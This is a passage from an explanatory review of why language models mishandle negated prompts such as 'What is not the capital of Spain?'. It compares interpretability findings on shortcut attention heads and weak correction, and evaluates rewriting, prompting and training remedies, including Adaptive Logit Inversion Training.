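Zhou and colleagues used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...", for which "dog" is a correct ending and "frog" is not. They put each of 162 questions into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of positive and negated prompts. They studied six open base models with about 7 billion parameters each. Base models have had pre-training but no further training to follow instructions.

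When asked to name an animal that is not an amphibian, a model could answer "dog" in two ways. In suppression, it raises the scores of animal names in general and lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new meaning, such as "mammal", and raises the scores of words that fit it.

Both processes depend on information about the "not" reaching the phrase it negates, which happens early. By layer 4 of Llama 3.1, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's activations at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained a negation. Attention in the middle layers then carries information from that phrase to the end of the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues switched off attention around layer 14, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply.

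Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to find evidence of construction in these middle layers. Attention raised the score of "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". They then used a language model to check the ten highest-scoring words from each of nine layers. In over 80% of the prompts, it found at least one word related to the meaning of the "not" phrase. In over 30%, it found words related to the negated idea itself among the lowest-scoring words, such as "Europeans" when the prompt ruled out Europe. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both processes but rely more on construction.

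The two percentages are weak evidence for that ranking. The judge had 90 chances to find a match, with ten words at each of nine layers, and its instructions listed "remaining" as a sign of "not biodegradable". The paper doesn't count such matches for prompts without a negation, which would show how many are accidental. The matches are probably not all accidental, because they were most common at layer 14, where switching off attention did the most harm. But the lowest-scoring words in a logit lens can be hard to interpret, so suppression may be more common than the 30% figure.

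Zhou and colleagues also looked at how the MLPs in later layers turn the constructed meaning into an answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an MLP's output into recurring patterns, and read about 50 patterns for each of roughly 20 prompts. For "not gases at room temperature", one pattern promoted "metal" and "silver". For a list of operating systems that are not open source, another promoted "Windows". They found patterns like these for only 8 of the prompts, so this step has less support than the earlier ones.

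### Late attention that restores the original answer

All six models did well on positive prompts and poorly on negated ones. Their sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the negation moved the logits in the right direction, was above 95%, so the low accuracy on negated prompts doesn't come from a failure to process the "not". Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in later layers was undoing this shift.

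To test this, they stopped attention from moving information between tokens from a chosen layer through the last. In those layers, each token could attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, which contains no useful information. This is a fairly mild change, because the final token normally gives 64 to 80% of its attention to these two positions. They tried every starting layer and reported the best result for each model.

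| Model | Accuracy on positive prompts | Accuracy on negated prompts | Negated prompts with late attention off | Best starting layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral 0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

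Simply damaging the models would push the scores towards 50%, the result of guessing between two words, so damage can't explain scores of 64 to 69%. The models also didn't just start to prefer the answer to the negated prompt, because their accuracy on positive prompts stayed close to normal. The reported gains are probably a little too high, because the same prompts were used to choose the best layer and to measure the result.

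The responsible heads, which Zhou and colleagues call shortcut attention heads, seem to promote words that often occur with the topic, such as "frog" with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt is negated. In Llama 3.1, these heads are around layer 17, only a few layers after the attention that helps with negation. Switching off attention only in much later layers made little difference.

However, about two thirds of the errors on negated prompts remained in Llama 3.1, where the error rate fell from 49.5% to 32.2%, and about four fifths remained in Qwen2.5. Some of these may come from harmful heads in earlier layers, which this method leaves on, but others may have nothing to do with attention in the later layers.

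Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its pre-training to see when the bias appears. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first, then rose again and levelled off, although the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage. We would expect this if a model learns which words go together before its handling of negation is strong enough to counteract those associations. Other researchers found a similar U-shaped curve when they compared models of different sizes on NeQA.

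This experiment measured only answers, so it doesn't show that the shortcut heads formed when accuracy fell. Still, all six models made these errors without training to follow instructions, so the bias must come from pre-training.

### The path of "not" through Gemma

Yoon and colleagues studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" in four instruction-trained models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. They first examined 1,540 question pairs in which Gemma had replaced its original answer with a suitable alternative.

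The shift for each swap is how far it moved the balance between the two answers, such as "Madrid" and "Paris", back toward its value for the original question. A shift of 0% means the swap had no effect, and 100% means it cancelled the whole effect of the negation on that balance.

The effect of "not" reached the final position mostly through other words:

1. In layers 8 to 11, attention carries it to the words that name the answer type, such as "the capital of". Undoing this step shifted the balance by 15%.
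2. In layers 22 to 25, attention carries it from those words to the final position. Undoing this step shifted the balance by 22%, as did the same swap for the remaining words of the prompt.
3. In layers 28 to 31, the final position pays less attention to words that identify the original answer, such as "Spain". Undoing this step shifted the balance by 16%.

The direct route from "not" to the final position accounted for only 1.3%. The figures come from separate swaps, so they don't prove that the steps form a single chain.

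At layer 22, negation changed the activation vector at the final position in nearly the same way for every question. The average similarity to the mean change was 0.85, where 1 means an identical direction. If the vector already contained an alternative answer, such as "Paris" for one question and "tennis" for another, we would expect the changes to differ more. The vector seems to contain a general signal that the question is negated, which later layers use to produce an alternative.

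### How well the signal replicated

If this average change carries the negation, subtracting it should bring back the original answer. Yoon and colleagues subtracted it at one layer in each of their four models. The table shows how often each model gave its original answer to the negated question, before and after the subtraction. The last column gives the layer where subtraction had the largest effect when they tried every layer.

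| Model | Layer tested | Original answer before | Original answer after | Shift in balance | Most effective layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% | 22.1% | 18 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% | 24.6% | 25 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% | −1.2% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 18 |

The result replicated well in the smaller Gemma model but poorly in Llama and Qwen. Subtraction at layer 24 had no effect on Llama and hardly changed the balance in Qwen. That layer was a poor choice for both models because the subtraction worked best at much earlier layers.

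For Llama, the choice of layer seems to explain most of the failure. In a later experiment on factual questions, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the signal at layer 14 for every token of the answer. The balance shifted by 21%, compared with 29% and 32% in the two Gemma models. In Qwen, the same procedure at layer 16 shifted it by only 5%. A single shared direction may therefore describe negation well in Gemma, plausibly in Llama, and poorly in Qwen.

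### Weaker retrieval and a favourite alternative

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the heads and neurons that respond to the signal in Gemma 3-12B. Some heads normally help retrieve the original answer by attending to words such as "Spain", and they do this less when the question is negated. Other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of" and raise the scores of cities in general. Some MLP neurons favour particular candidates, such as "Paris".

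A few of these parts have a large effect. Giving five heads and 256 neurons the values they had for the original question shifted the balance by 35% and brought back the original answer in 56% of cases. The same change to random heads and neurons shifted it by only 2%. The 256 neurons are less than 0.1% of the neurons in the later layers. But the 35% shift still leaves most of the effect of negation unexplained.

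One of the heads that supports the answer type also makes the original answer less probable. When Yoon and colleagues removed its output, the original answer became about four times as probable on average, and the alternative became about 40% less probable. Removing a head that only supported cities in general should not have this effect.

The neurons, too, seem to work largely by suppression. Doubling their response to the negation made the original answer nearly 4,000 times less probable on average. It also made the alternative about three times less probable, so the alternative gained only relative to the original answer.

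To see what negation leaves unchanged, Yoon and colleagues searched the model's vectors for directions that control the type of answer and directions that control which answer of that type the model gives. Negation had little effect on the directions for type. This fits the finding that when negation changes an answer, the new answer is usually of the right type.

Negation shifted the directions that control the choice of answer, and the shift was similar for all questions of a given type, whatever their original answers. This shift favoured the answer that the model gave most often to negated questions of that type. The result supports the idea that models have favourite alternatives, which the answer counts alone could not establish.

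### The same changes, but weaker, in failures

A model that repeats its answer might not respond to the negation at all, or might respond too weakly. To find out which, Yoon and colleagues compared Gemma 3-12B's successes and failures on factual questions. They measured how much attention one head in layer 31 paid to words such as "Spain".

| Outcome | Attention in the original question | Attention in the negated question |
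|---|---|---|
| The answer changed | 36.3% | 8.6% |
| The model repeated its answer | 38.1% | 17.2% |

The head responded to the negation in both successes and failures, but less in the failures. This difference also appeared within single questions, so question difficulty can't fully explain it. For 150 questions, the model succeeded with some negation cues, such as "not" or "never", and failed with others. The head's attention averaged 8.5% for the successful versions and 16.2% for the failed ones.

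This head is a clear sign of the weaker response but not a major cause of it. When Yoon and colleagues restored only the information it copies from words such as "Spain", the balance in successful cases moved by less than 1%.

To better test the weak-correction account, Yoon and colleagues strengthened the correction on questions where each model had repeated its answer. They removed the information that five heads copied from words such as "Spain", doubled the response of 256 neurons, or did both. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

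| Model | Retrieval by five heads removed | Response of 256 neurons doubled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 84.2% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 94.9% | 58.6% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 97.2% | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 60.0% | 54.3% |

Making both changes altered 33 to 46% of the repeated answers, far more than making the same changes to random heads and neurons. A stronger correction can therefore overturn some errors in all four models, but these figures don't show how many of the new answers were correct.

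The results also give little support to the idea that poorly suppressed retrieval causes most failures. Except in the smaller Gemma model, removing the five heads' retrieval changed fewer than one in ten answers. Nearly all of the effect came from the neurons.

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the original answer has stronger support in cases where the model fails to change it after negation, which would help explain why models repeat confident answers more often. They measured how much the selected heads raised that answer's probability before the question was negated. This support was not clearly greater in failures for any of the four models, and it was clearly weaker for the smaller Gemma model. If confident answers are harder to overturn, the extra support must come from elsewhere in the model.

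### A competing shortcut or a weak correction

The two accounts agree that the model responds to the negation and that its effect reaches the final position through other words in the prompt. This effect makes the original answer less likely and alternatives more likely.

Both teams also studied Llama 3.1-8B, in its base and instruction-trained versions. Attention around layer 14 mattered most in the base version, and subtracting the negation signal worked best at layer 13 in the instruction-trained version. The two results are at almost the same depth, which is further evidence that layer 24 was the wrong place to test Llama.

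| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." | "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
| Correct answers without the "not" | Usually many | Usually one |
| Models | Six base models | Four instruction-trained models |
| What counts as a failure | The wrong word of two has the higher logit | The model writes its original answer again |
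| Explanation of failures | Late attention restores the original answer | The correction is too weak |
| Main test | Switch off late attention | Strengthen the correction |
| Result | 18 to 38% fewer errors | 33 to 46% of repeated answers changed |

The difference in prompts may explain why Zhou and colleagues found more construction. "Not an amphibian" suggests other animal groups, such as mammals, and "not gas" suggests solids and liquids. "Not the capital of Spain" has no such natural counterpart, so a model has little to construct and may default to a city it often produces.

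The two explanations could also describe the same events. If a head still retrieves "Madrid" from "Spain" in the negated question, Zhou and colleagues could call it a shortcut head, and Yoon and colleagues could say that the negation had not suppressed it enough. Neither experiment rules out the other explanation, because a change in the strength of either the retrieval or the suppression can change the result.

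Results from a related task give some support to both. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The capital of France is ..." and told it not to use the word "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 5% of attempts when it had been unlikely to use it without the instruction, and in 44% when it had been very likely to. This resembles the tendency to repeat confident answers more often, although the relationship again varied a lot between prompts.

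Rana then compared successes and failures among prompts for which the forbidden word had been very likely. In the last layer, the MLP raised the word's logit more in failures than in successes (12.4 versus 9.7), and attention lowered it less (0.8 versus 1.2). Some difference is inevitable, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the model outputs the forbidden word.

These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that late attention causes the failure. In Rana's experiment, attention in the last layers suppressed the forbidden word, and the MLPs promoted it. But the instruction included that word, which gave attention something specific to suppress, whereas the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid.

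Naming a word to forbid it can also make a model more likely to produce it, much as telling people not to think of a white bear makes them think of one. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that some middle-layer heads amplify a forbidden word, while early layers suppress it. Rana found that the instruction raised the word's probability in only 27% of failures, so this effect is not typical. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a forbidden concept usually leaves a weaker trace inside the model than one the prompt simply mentions. This effect can't explain why models repeat "Madrid" when the question doesn't name it.

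An experiment to separate the two explanations should test both on the same model and the same prompts. Llama 3.1-8B is a good choice because both teams have already located important parts of it. A researcher could collect prompts of both types on which the model repeats its answer, then track the scores of "Madrid" and the best alternative across the layers. If a late shortcut causes the repeated answer, the alternative should score higher than "Madrid" in the middle layers and then fall below it. If the correction is too weak, the alternative should never score higher.

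Zhou and colleagues raised accuracy on negated prompts by using the logit lens to read the answer from an earlier layer. Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points in Mistral, but by only 3 in Llama 3.1 and 2 in Qwen2.5. This suggests that Mistral often ranks the correct answer first until a late layer and then replaces it with a wrong one, while the other two models seldom do. Because the logit lens can misread earlier layers, researchers should also switch off the shortcut heads without changing the correction, and strengthen the correction without changing those heads. The results may differ between models, or between phrases such as "not an amphibian" and "not the capital of Spain".

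### The comparison with people

Yoon and colleagues contrast these models with people, who, on some accounts, first think of the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. A person who thinks of Madrid can reject it and choose another city. The models seem to make Madrid less available and promote an answer they tend to give, without a reliable check that this answer isn't Madrid.

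The evidence about people is mixed. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* describes a 1983 study of the N400, a brain response that is stronger when a word doesn't fit its context. The response was stronger for "A bee is not a truck", which is true, than for "A bee is not an insect", which is false. This early response depended on whether the two nouns were related rather than on the negation, which suggests that people first process the meaning of the sentence without the "not".

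But *Looks at what isn't there* reports eye movements that conflict with this account. People never looked more at the situation the sentence ruled out than at the real one.

The effect of a negation also depends on the number of alternatives. *"Looking at" Negation* (Orenes, 2021) describes an experiment in which people heard "the figure is not blue" while looking at coloured figures. If they knew the figure was either blue or yellow, they eventually looked at the yellow one, but if it could have been any of four colours, they looked at the blue one. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is more like the version with four colours, because ruling out Madrid doesn't single out another city.

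The two studies of language models also draw on the same human research for different purposes. Zhou and colleagues cite Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, as support for construction. In one experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "not good" and moved a cursor to show what the phrases meant. The cursor first moved slightly towards "good" and then towards "bad", but stopped short of where people placed "bad" itself. Brain recordings from a separate experiment suggested that "not" weakens the meaning of "good" without turning it into "bad". Zuanazzi and colleagues interpret this as suppression, so their study is odd evidence for construction.

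Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, caution that these results cover only adjectives with clear opposites and may not apply to nouns, verbs or whole sentences. None of these experiments asked people to name something that is not the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues' contrast is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about people, but they tested only the models.

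## Remedies: rewriting, prompting and training

The main remedies for negation insensitivity are rewriting the model's input, changing its instructions, and training it further. Training has had the largest effect on question pairs. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on negated questions from PopQA, and its repetition rate on new PopQA questions fell from 42% to 3%. On the other five sources in their benchmark, the rate fell from 53% to 15%. Rewriting and prompting are easier to try, but their gains have been smaller and less consistent.

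### Restating the negation in affirmative terms

If a model has trouble with a negated sentence, we can give it a version without the negation as well. Rezaei and Blanco (2024), in *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, tested this on CONDAQA, the dataset of questions about negations in Wikipedia passages. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the sentence in the passage that contains the negation.
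2. Have a language model restate it without one. For example, an island that "became completely uninhabited" becomes an island that "became vacant".
3. Add the restatement after the passage and question, so that the answering model sees both versions.

They tried two models for the second step. One was trained on over 153,000 pairs of negated sentences and affirmative restatements. The other generated five ordinary paraphrases, and they used the first that contained no negation.

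The method still requires some training, because the answering model, RoBERTa-large, was trained on CONDAQA questions that included the restatements. The model also needs the restatements at test time. Without them, it scored 62.8%, worse than a model that was never given any.

| Text added to the passage and question | Accuracy | Group consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | 29.6% |
| The negated sentence again | 65.2% | 31.1% |
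| An ordinary paraphrase | 65.7% | 28.4% |
| Restatement from the specialised model | 67.1% | 31.4% |
| First paraphrase without a negation | 66.4% | 31.7% |

The rise in accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1% is statistically significant, but the restatement beat an ordinary paraphrase by only 1.4 points. Repeating the negated sentence did almost as well as the restatement on group consistency, which requires correct answers for all four versions of a passage. The accuracy figures support Rezaei and Blanco's conclusion that the method does more than point to the relevant sentence, but the group consistency figures barely support it.

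The restatements were also unreliable. In a sample of 100, 23% of the specialised model's restatements still contained a negation, and only 64% kept the original meaning. Some dropped the negated word, so "the unpopular central government" became "the central government". The answering model still had the original sentence, which may be why such mistakes did little harm.

### When no faithful restatement exists

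A faithful restatement must rule out exactly what the negation rules out. For whole numbers, "odd" is faithful to "not even", but "sad" is too narrow for "not happy" because a person can be neither happy nor sad. Rezaei and Blanco give "sad" for "not happy" as an example of replacing a negated adjective, the most common kind of change among the restatements that corrected an error.

Some sentences cannot be restated naturally without negation. One example describes a membrane rich in "an unusual phospholipid", and "unusual" is hard to express without some kind of negation. The specialised model left a negation in 23 sentences, and a person could restate only 15 of them without one.

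Rewriting questions raises the same difficulty, although this study restated only sentences from passages. "Who didn't sign the contract?" could become "Who refused to sign the contract?", but somebody who was away that day neither signed nor refused. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has no affirmative equivalent. The closest version is "Name a city other than the capital of Spain". It sounds more natural, and nobody would read "other than" as a mistake, but the model still has to exclude Madrid. Cai and colleagues found that the vision-language models they tested did poorly on questions that expressed exclusion without the usual negation words.

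For questions like this, it may be safer to exclude the wrong answer outside the model. A program could ask the model for the capital of Spain, ask separately for several cities, and delete Madrid from the list. This works only if the model knows the answer to the question without the negation and the program can recognise that answer in different wordings.

### Prompts that warn about negation

Users can prompt a model to watch for negations. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tested four short prompts on about 90,000 statements that a model had to label true or false. Two of the prompts were warnings, such as "Pay attention to any negation", and two described the model as an expert on language or negation.

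IBM's Granite 3.0 with 2 billion parameters improved the most, gaining 3.17 percentage points, from 57.8% to 60.9%. Qwen2.5-14B gained 1.7 points from one warning but did worse with the other three prompts. Qwen1.5-1.8B did worse with all four, and the two oldest models stayed near 50% throughout.

Barreto and Jana also report a 25-point gain on statements with distractors, which are unrelated words, as in "A use may be a document in certain contexts". Granite's accuracy on these statements rose from 7% to 32%, which is still worse than guessing. The gain may also come from a change in how often the model answers "true". When FLAN-T5 was prompted to act as a linguist, its accuracy on the same statements fell from 90% to 50%, but its overall accuracy stayed at about 51%. Overall accuracy should have fallen too if the model had become much worse at interpreting the statements.

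The warning that listed negation words increased attention to those words in four of the five models, but accuracy rose in only one of the four. This is less surprising given that "not" affects an answer mostly through other words in the prompt. Swapping the order of the warning and the question changed accuracy about as much as most of the warnings did, lowering it by 2.4 points in the smaller Qwen1.5 model and raising it by 2.2 in a larger one.

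### Prompts that ask for reasoning

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, tested prompts on question pairs. They took questions and their passages from TriviaQA and wrote each question in four formats: yes-or-no, multiple choice, gap-filling and open. In one open question, Mistral-7B correctly named Jimi Hendrix as the guitarist who set fire to his guitar at a 1967 festival. It named him again when asked who did *not* do so.

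The table shows the share of open questions for which each model gave the original answer to both the original and negated versions. This share is a little lower than the repetition rate because its total includes questions whose original version the model got wrong. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, one had the model split the question into smaller ones, and one had it criticise and revise its answer.

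| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Smaller questions | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43.0% | 39.6% | 44.7% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.3% | 32.0% | 30.1% | 24.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.8% | 27.0% | 26.1% | 28.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.1% | 23.0% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped all four models, but only by 1 to 3 points. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 356 questions, so gains this small could be due to chance. On multiple-choice questions, the same prompt reduced repetition by 13 to 24 points, perhaps because a list of alternatives makes it easier for models to use the reasoning. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the failures to mistakes in early steps that carry over into the answer.

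Adding solved examples to the prompt can also make the problem worse. With eight examples, Llama 3.1 repeated its answers on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions more often when no example contained a negation than when all did. The effect was reversed for gap-filling, where repetition was 55.7% with no negated examples and 61.4% with only negated ones.

Kim and colleagues then combined GPT-3.5, Llama and Claude. When the three models voted on open questions, the repeated share rose to 50.8%, higher than for any of them alone. This is probably because the models that handle the negation correctly name different people, while those that ignore it all name Hendrix, so Hendrix gets the most votes. Debate between the models reduced the share to 25.6%, only slightly below the 26.1% for Claude alone. Debate helped much more on yes-or-no questions, where the share fell to 6.5%, compared with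 30.9% for the best single model.

The largest improvement on open questions came from training a model to reason at length. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B gave the original question's correct answer to both the original and negated versions of 46.9% of questions, compared with 17.4% for the reasoning version. Among the original questions each model answered correctly, it repeated its answer after negation about 53% and 20% of the time, respectively. These results are better evidence that reasoning helps with open questions than results from tests with answer options. The reasoning version answered slightly fewer original questions correctly (86.0% compared with 88.8%).

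Step-by-step reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model handles every kind of negation. *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (2023) reports that dozens of models reasoning this way still made errors when a word such as "plausible" was changed to "implausible". Newer models may do better.

### Adding negated questions to the training data

We can also train a model on negated questions with their correct answers. These answers are easy to produce when a question names two candidates, because negating the question changes the answer from one candidate to the other. *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering* (Asai and Hajishirzi, 2020) does this with HotpotQA, a dataset that includes comparison questions. For example, Time Inc. owns *Golf Magazine* but not *El Nuevo Cojo*, so the answer changes from the first to the second when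 the question asks which of the two it does not own. The paper also swaps words for their opposites, such as "more" for "less".

One study added 3,538 new questions to about 90,000 existing ones and trained RoBERTa on both. The share of comparison questions with inconsistent answers fell from 65.2% to 6.3%, and F1 on the original questions rose from 75.5 to 78.0. The 6.3% covers swapped opposites as well as negations, so it doesn't measure how often the model repeats its answer when a question is negated.

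The improvement did not come merely from having more data. On WIQA, a dataset about causes and effects, adding ordinary paraphrases left inconsistency at about 12%, while adding questions based on logical rules halved it to 6%. Asai and Hajishirzi also tried a penalty for treating the two versions differently:

penalty = | log p(right answer to the original) − log p(right answer to the opposite question) |

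The penalty is zero when the model gives both right answers the same probability, even if that probability is low, so it has to be combined with ordinary training on the right answers. On HotpotQA, adding the penalty made results slightly worse.

When a negated question names two candidate answers, a model can learn to handle it by always choosing the one it would reject if the question weren't negated. That doesn't help with "What is not the capital of Spain?", which names no candidates.

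Fine-tuning on negated examples can produce nearly perfect scores on similar test items. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* gives the example of NMoNLI, a test of inferences involving negation, on which BERT-large scored 6% after training on ordinary inference data. Models trained on examples from NMoNLI and a similar test scored over 99% on several parts of them. These models may have learned the pattern of the test. Sen and Saffari's SQuAD 2.0 model rarely repeated its answer when a question was negated, but it had probably learned only to respond "no answer" to questions containing a negation word.

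### Penalising the original answer

Training on correct answers requires someone to supply them. Unlikelihood training only requires a wrong answer, which it makes less probable. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, applied it to BERT-base with the loss

loss = −log(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the wrong word. If p is 0.9, the loss is 2.30, and if p is 0.1, the loss is only 0.11. Training therefore mainly changes wrong words to which the model gives a high probability.

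The wrong words came from sentences that a program had negated. For example, the model reads "Humans have a rational soul", followed by "Humans do not have a rational ...", and training makes "soul" less probable. Many Wikipedia sentences make sense only in context, so without the first sentence the model could not know that the negated one was supposed to be false. Other examples kept the second sentence positive and trained the model to keep its earlier predictions.

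Hosseini and colleagues tested the model on Kassner and Schütze's negated statements. The error rate is the share of statements for which the model's top prediction was the original reference answer.

| Source of statements | Before training | After training without the unlikelihood loss | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.61% | 4.97% | 2.10% |
| ConceptNet | 2.24% | 1.19% | 0.73% |
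| T-REx | 21.42% | 21.77% | 11.86% |
| Google-RE | 3.76% | 3.99% | 1.10% |

On the SQuAD statements, the error rate fell from 8.61% to 2.10%, or from about 26 errors to 6. More than half of that improvement occurred without the unlikelihood loss, which is odd because the model was then only learning to keep its old predictions. Part of the improvement may be chance, since there were so few statements. The results for T-REx and Google-RE are more convincing because errors fell only when the loss was included. Accuracy on the original statements barely changed.

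Some of the new answers were sensible. After "iOS is not developed by", the first choice changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft". But after "Charles Nodier did not die in", it changed from "Paris" to "vain", with "error" and "doubt" as the next choices. This still counts as a success in the error rate. The loss penalizes one word without indicating what kind of word should replace it.

The method did not work well on BERT-large. With the same learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, the SQuAD error rose slightly, from 7.95% to 8.28%. A learning rate ten times higher reduced the error to 4.97%, but accuracy on the original SQuAD statements fell from 16.8% to 11.6%.

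Later training can also undo the benefit. After fine-tuning on RTE, a small inference dataset, BERT-base with the negation training was 9 points more accurate on negated examples than BERT-base without it. After fine-tuning on the much larger SNLI and MNLI, it was only 1.8 and 0.3 points ahead. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the model forgot what it had learned about negation. Mixing some of the negation training into the fine-tuning on MNLI did not help.

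### Training on "un-" and other affixes

Rezaei and Blanco later developed a training method that requires no extra input text when the model answers. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, BERT and RoBERTa read one sentence and predict whether the next contains a negation. For example, a sentence about a forecast of sunny skies might be followed by "But it didn't stay that way." In a second task, the model sees two sentences and decides whether the pair is original or a program has altered it by adding or removing a negation. The examples come from Wikipedia and need no manual labeling.

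The reported gains on CONDAQA ranged from 1.8 to 9.1%. BERT-large improved from 48.5% to about 52% with either task. Its group consistency rose from 3.6% to 8.4% with the first task and 11.1% with the second, both still very low. The second task may work better because the model has to judge whether a negation fits the meaning.

These tasks used only "not", "n't" and "never". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, from September 2026, extends the first task to 214 cues, including 167 words with affixes, such as "unable", and 11 phrases, such as "no longer". The table shows Llama 3.2-3B's accuracy before training and after training on each type of cue.

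| Test | Before | Affixes | Single words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONDAQA | 58.9% | 59.6% | 59.1% | 59.3% |
| NeQA | 63.0% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| NevIR | 47.8% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| NMoNLI | 48.5% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| ScoNe-NLI | 53.4% | 64.4% | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The paper concludes that affixes give the largest gains, but the differences between cue types are mostly small. On NevIR, where the model chooses between two documents, training raised accuracy only from slightly below chance to slightly above it. The differences on NeQA are larger, but that test has only 100 questions.

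The largest reported gain on CONDAQA is for RoBERTa-large, whose accuracy rose from 54.1% to 68.0% after training on affixes. Most of this gain probably has little to do with negation. Rezaei and Blanco reached 64.9% with the same model in 2024 by fine-tuning it for longer. In a control experiment in the 2026 paper, further training on sentences without negations raised accuracy to 63.9%. Training on affixes therefore probably adds 3 or 4 points.

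A fairer comparison used six cues of each type and the same number of examples for each cue. Affixes came first or tied for first in all eight results, usually by a point or less. The paper suggests that they may help slightly more because models already handle common words such as "not" better. But none of the five tests measures how often a model repeats its answer to an open question when the question is negated.

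### Adaptive Logit Inversion Training

Yoon and colleagues concluded that negation often moves a model towards the right answer, but not far enough. Their remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, teaches the model to make the same change more strongly. It starts with the logits that an untrained copy of the model gives to candidates for the first token of the answer, then calculates a target:

target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

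When β is 1, the target equals the negated logits. A larger β exaggerates the effect of the negation. The method uses the smallest β, starting from 1, that puts another token ahead of the original answer by at least α times the gap between the two highest original logits. Because α is fixed, a more confident original answer requires a larger correction.

The following invented example has only two candidates and sets α to one half.

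| | Madrid | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 10 | 6 |
| Negated question | 8 | 7 |
| Change | −2 | +1 |
| Target, with the change doubled | 6 | 8 |

The negation lowers Madrid's score from 10 to 8 and raises Paris's from 6 to 7, so Madrid is still ahead. The original gap is 4, so Paris has to lead by 2. Doubling the change achieves this, because Madrid's score becomes 10 + 2 × (−2) = 6 and Paris's becomes 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. If these were the only possible words, the probability of "Madrid" would fall from 73% before training to 12% in the target.

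Suppose the model had been more confident, with Madrid at 14 for the original question and 12 for the negated one. Madrid would lead by 8 on the original question, so Paris would have to lead by 4 on the negated one. The method would then multiply the change by 4, giving targets of 6 for Madrid and 10 for Paris.

In their experiments, Yoon and colleagues set α to 1, which required a lead equal to the full original gap, and capped β at 20. In the first example, Paris would have to lead by 4, and β would be about 2.7.

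Training then adjusts the model to match the target probabilities on negated questions while keeping its answers to the original questions:

loss = D(model's probabilities, target probabilities) + 4 × (penalty for changes on the original question)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

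The main advantage is that nobody has to write answers to the negated questions. But the method can only strengthen a change the model already makes. If the negation moves every alternative further behind "Madrid", no value of β will help, and the method leaves the target unchanged. Also, because the method uses only the first token, the target cannot favour "New Delhi" over "New York" if both begin with the token "New".

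Zhou and colleagues found that switching off attention in later layers improved accuracy on negated prompts, but they did not test its effect on open question pairs.

### Comparison with other training methods

Yoon and colleagues compared their method with three others, using the same question pairs and the same penalty for changing the original answers:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to give a particular alternative. Here, the alternative was the model's own answer to another question about the same kind of fact, chosen at random.
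- **Unlikelihood training** makes the original answer less probable.
- **Direct preference optimization** trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original answer more strongly than it did before training.

For each question type, diversity is 100% minus the most common answer's share of all answers to the negated questions. A model that answered "Paris" every time would have a diversity of 0%.

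| Method | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other sources | Right type, PopQA | Right type, other sources | Diversity, PopQA | Diversity, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1% | 46.9% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 80.1% |
| Adaptive Logit Inversion Training | 96.6% | 85.0% | 99.9% | 97.6% | 86.5% | 76.3% |
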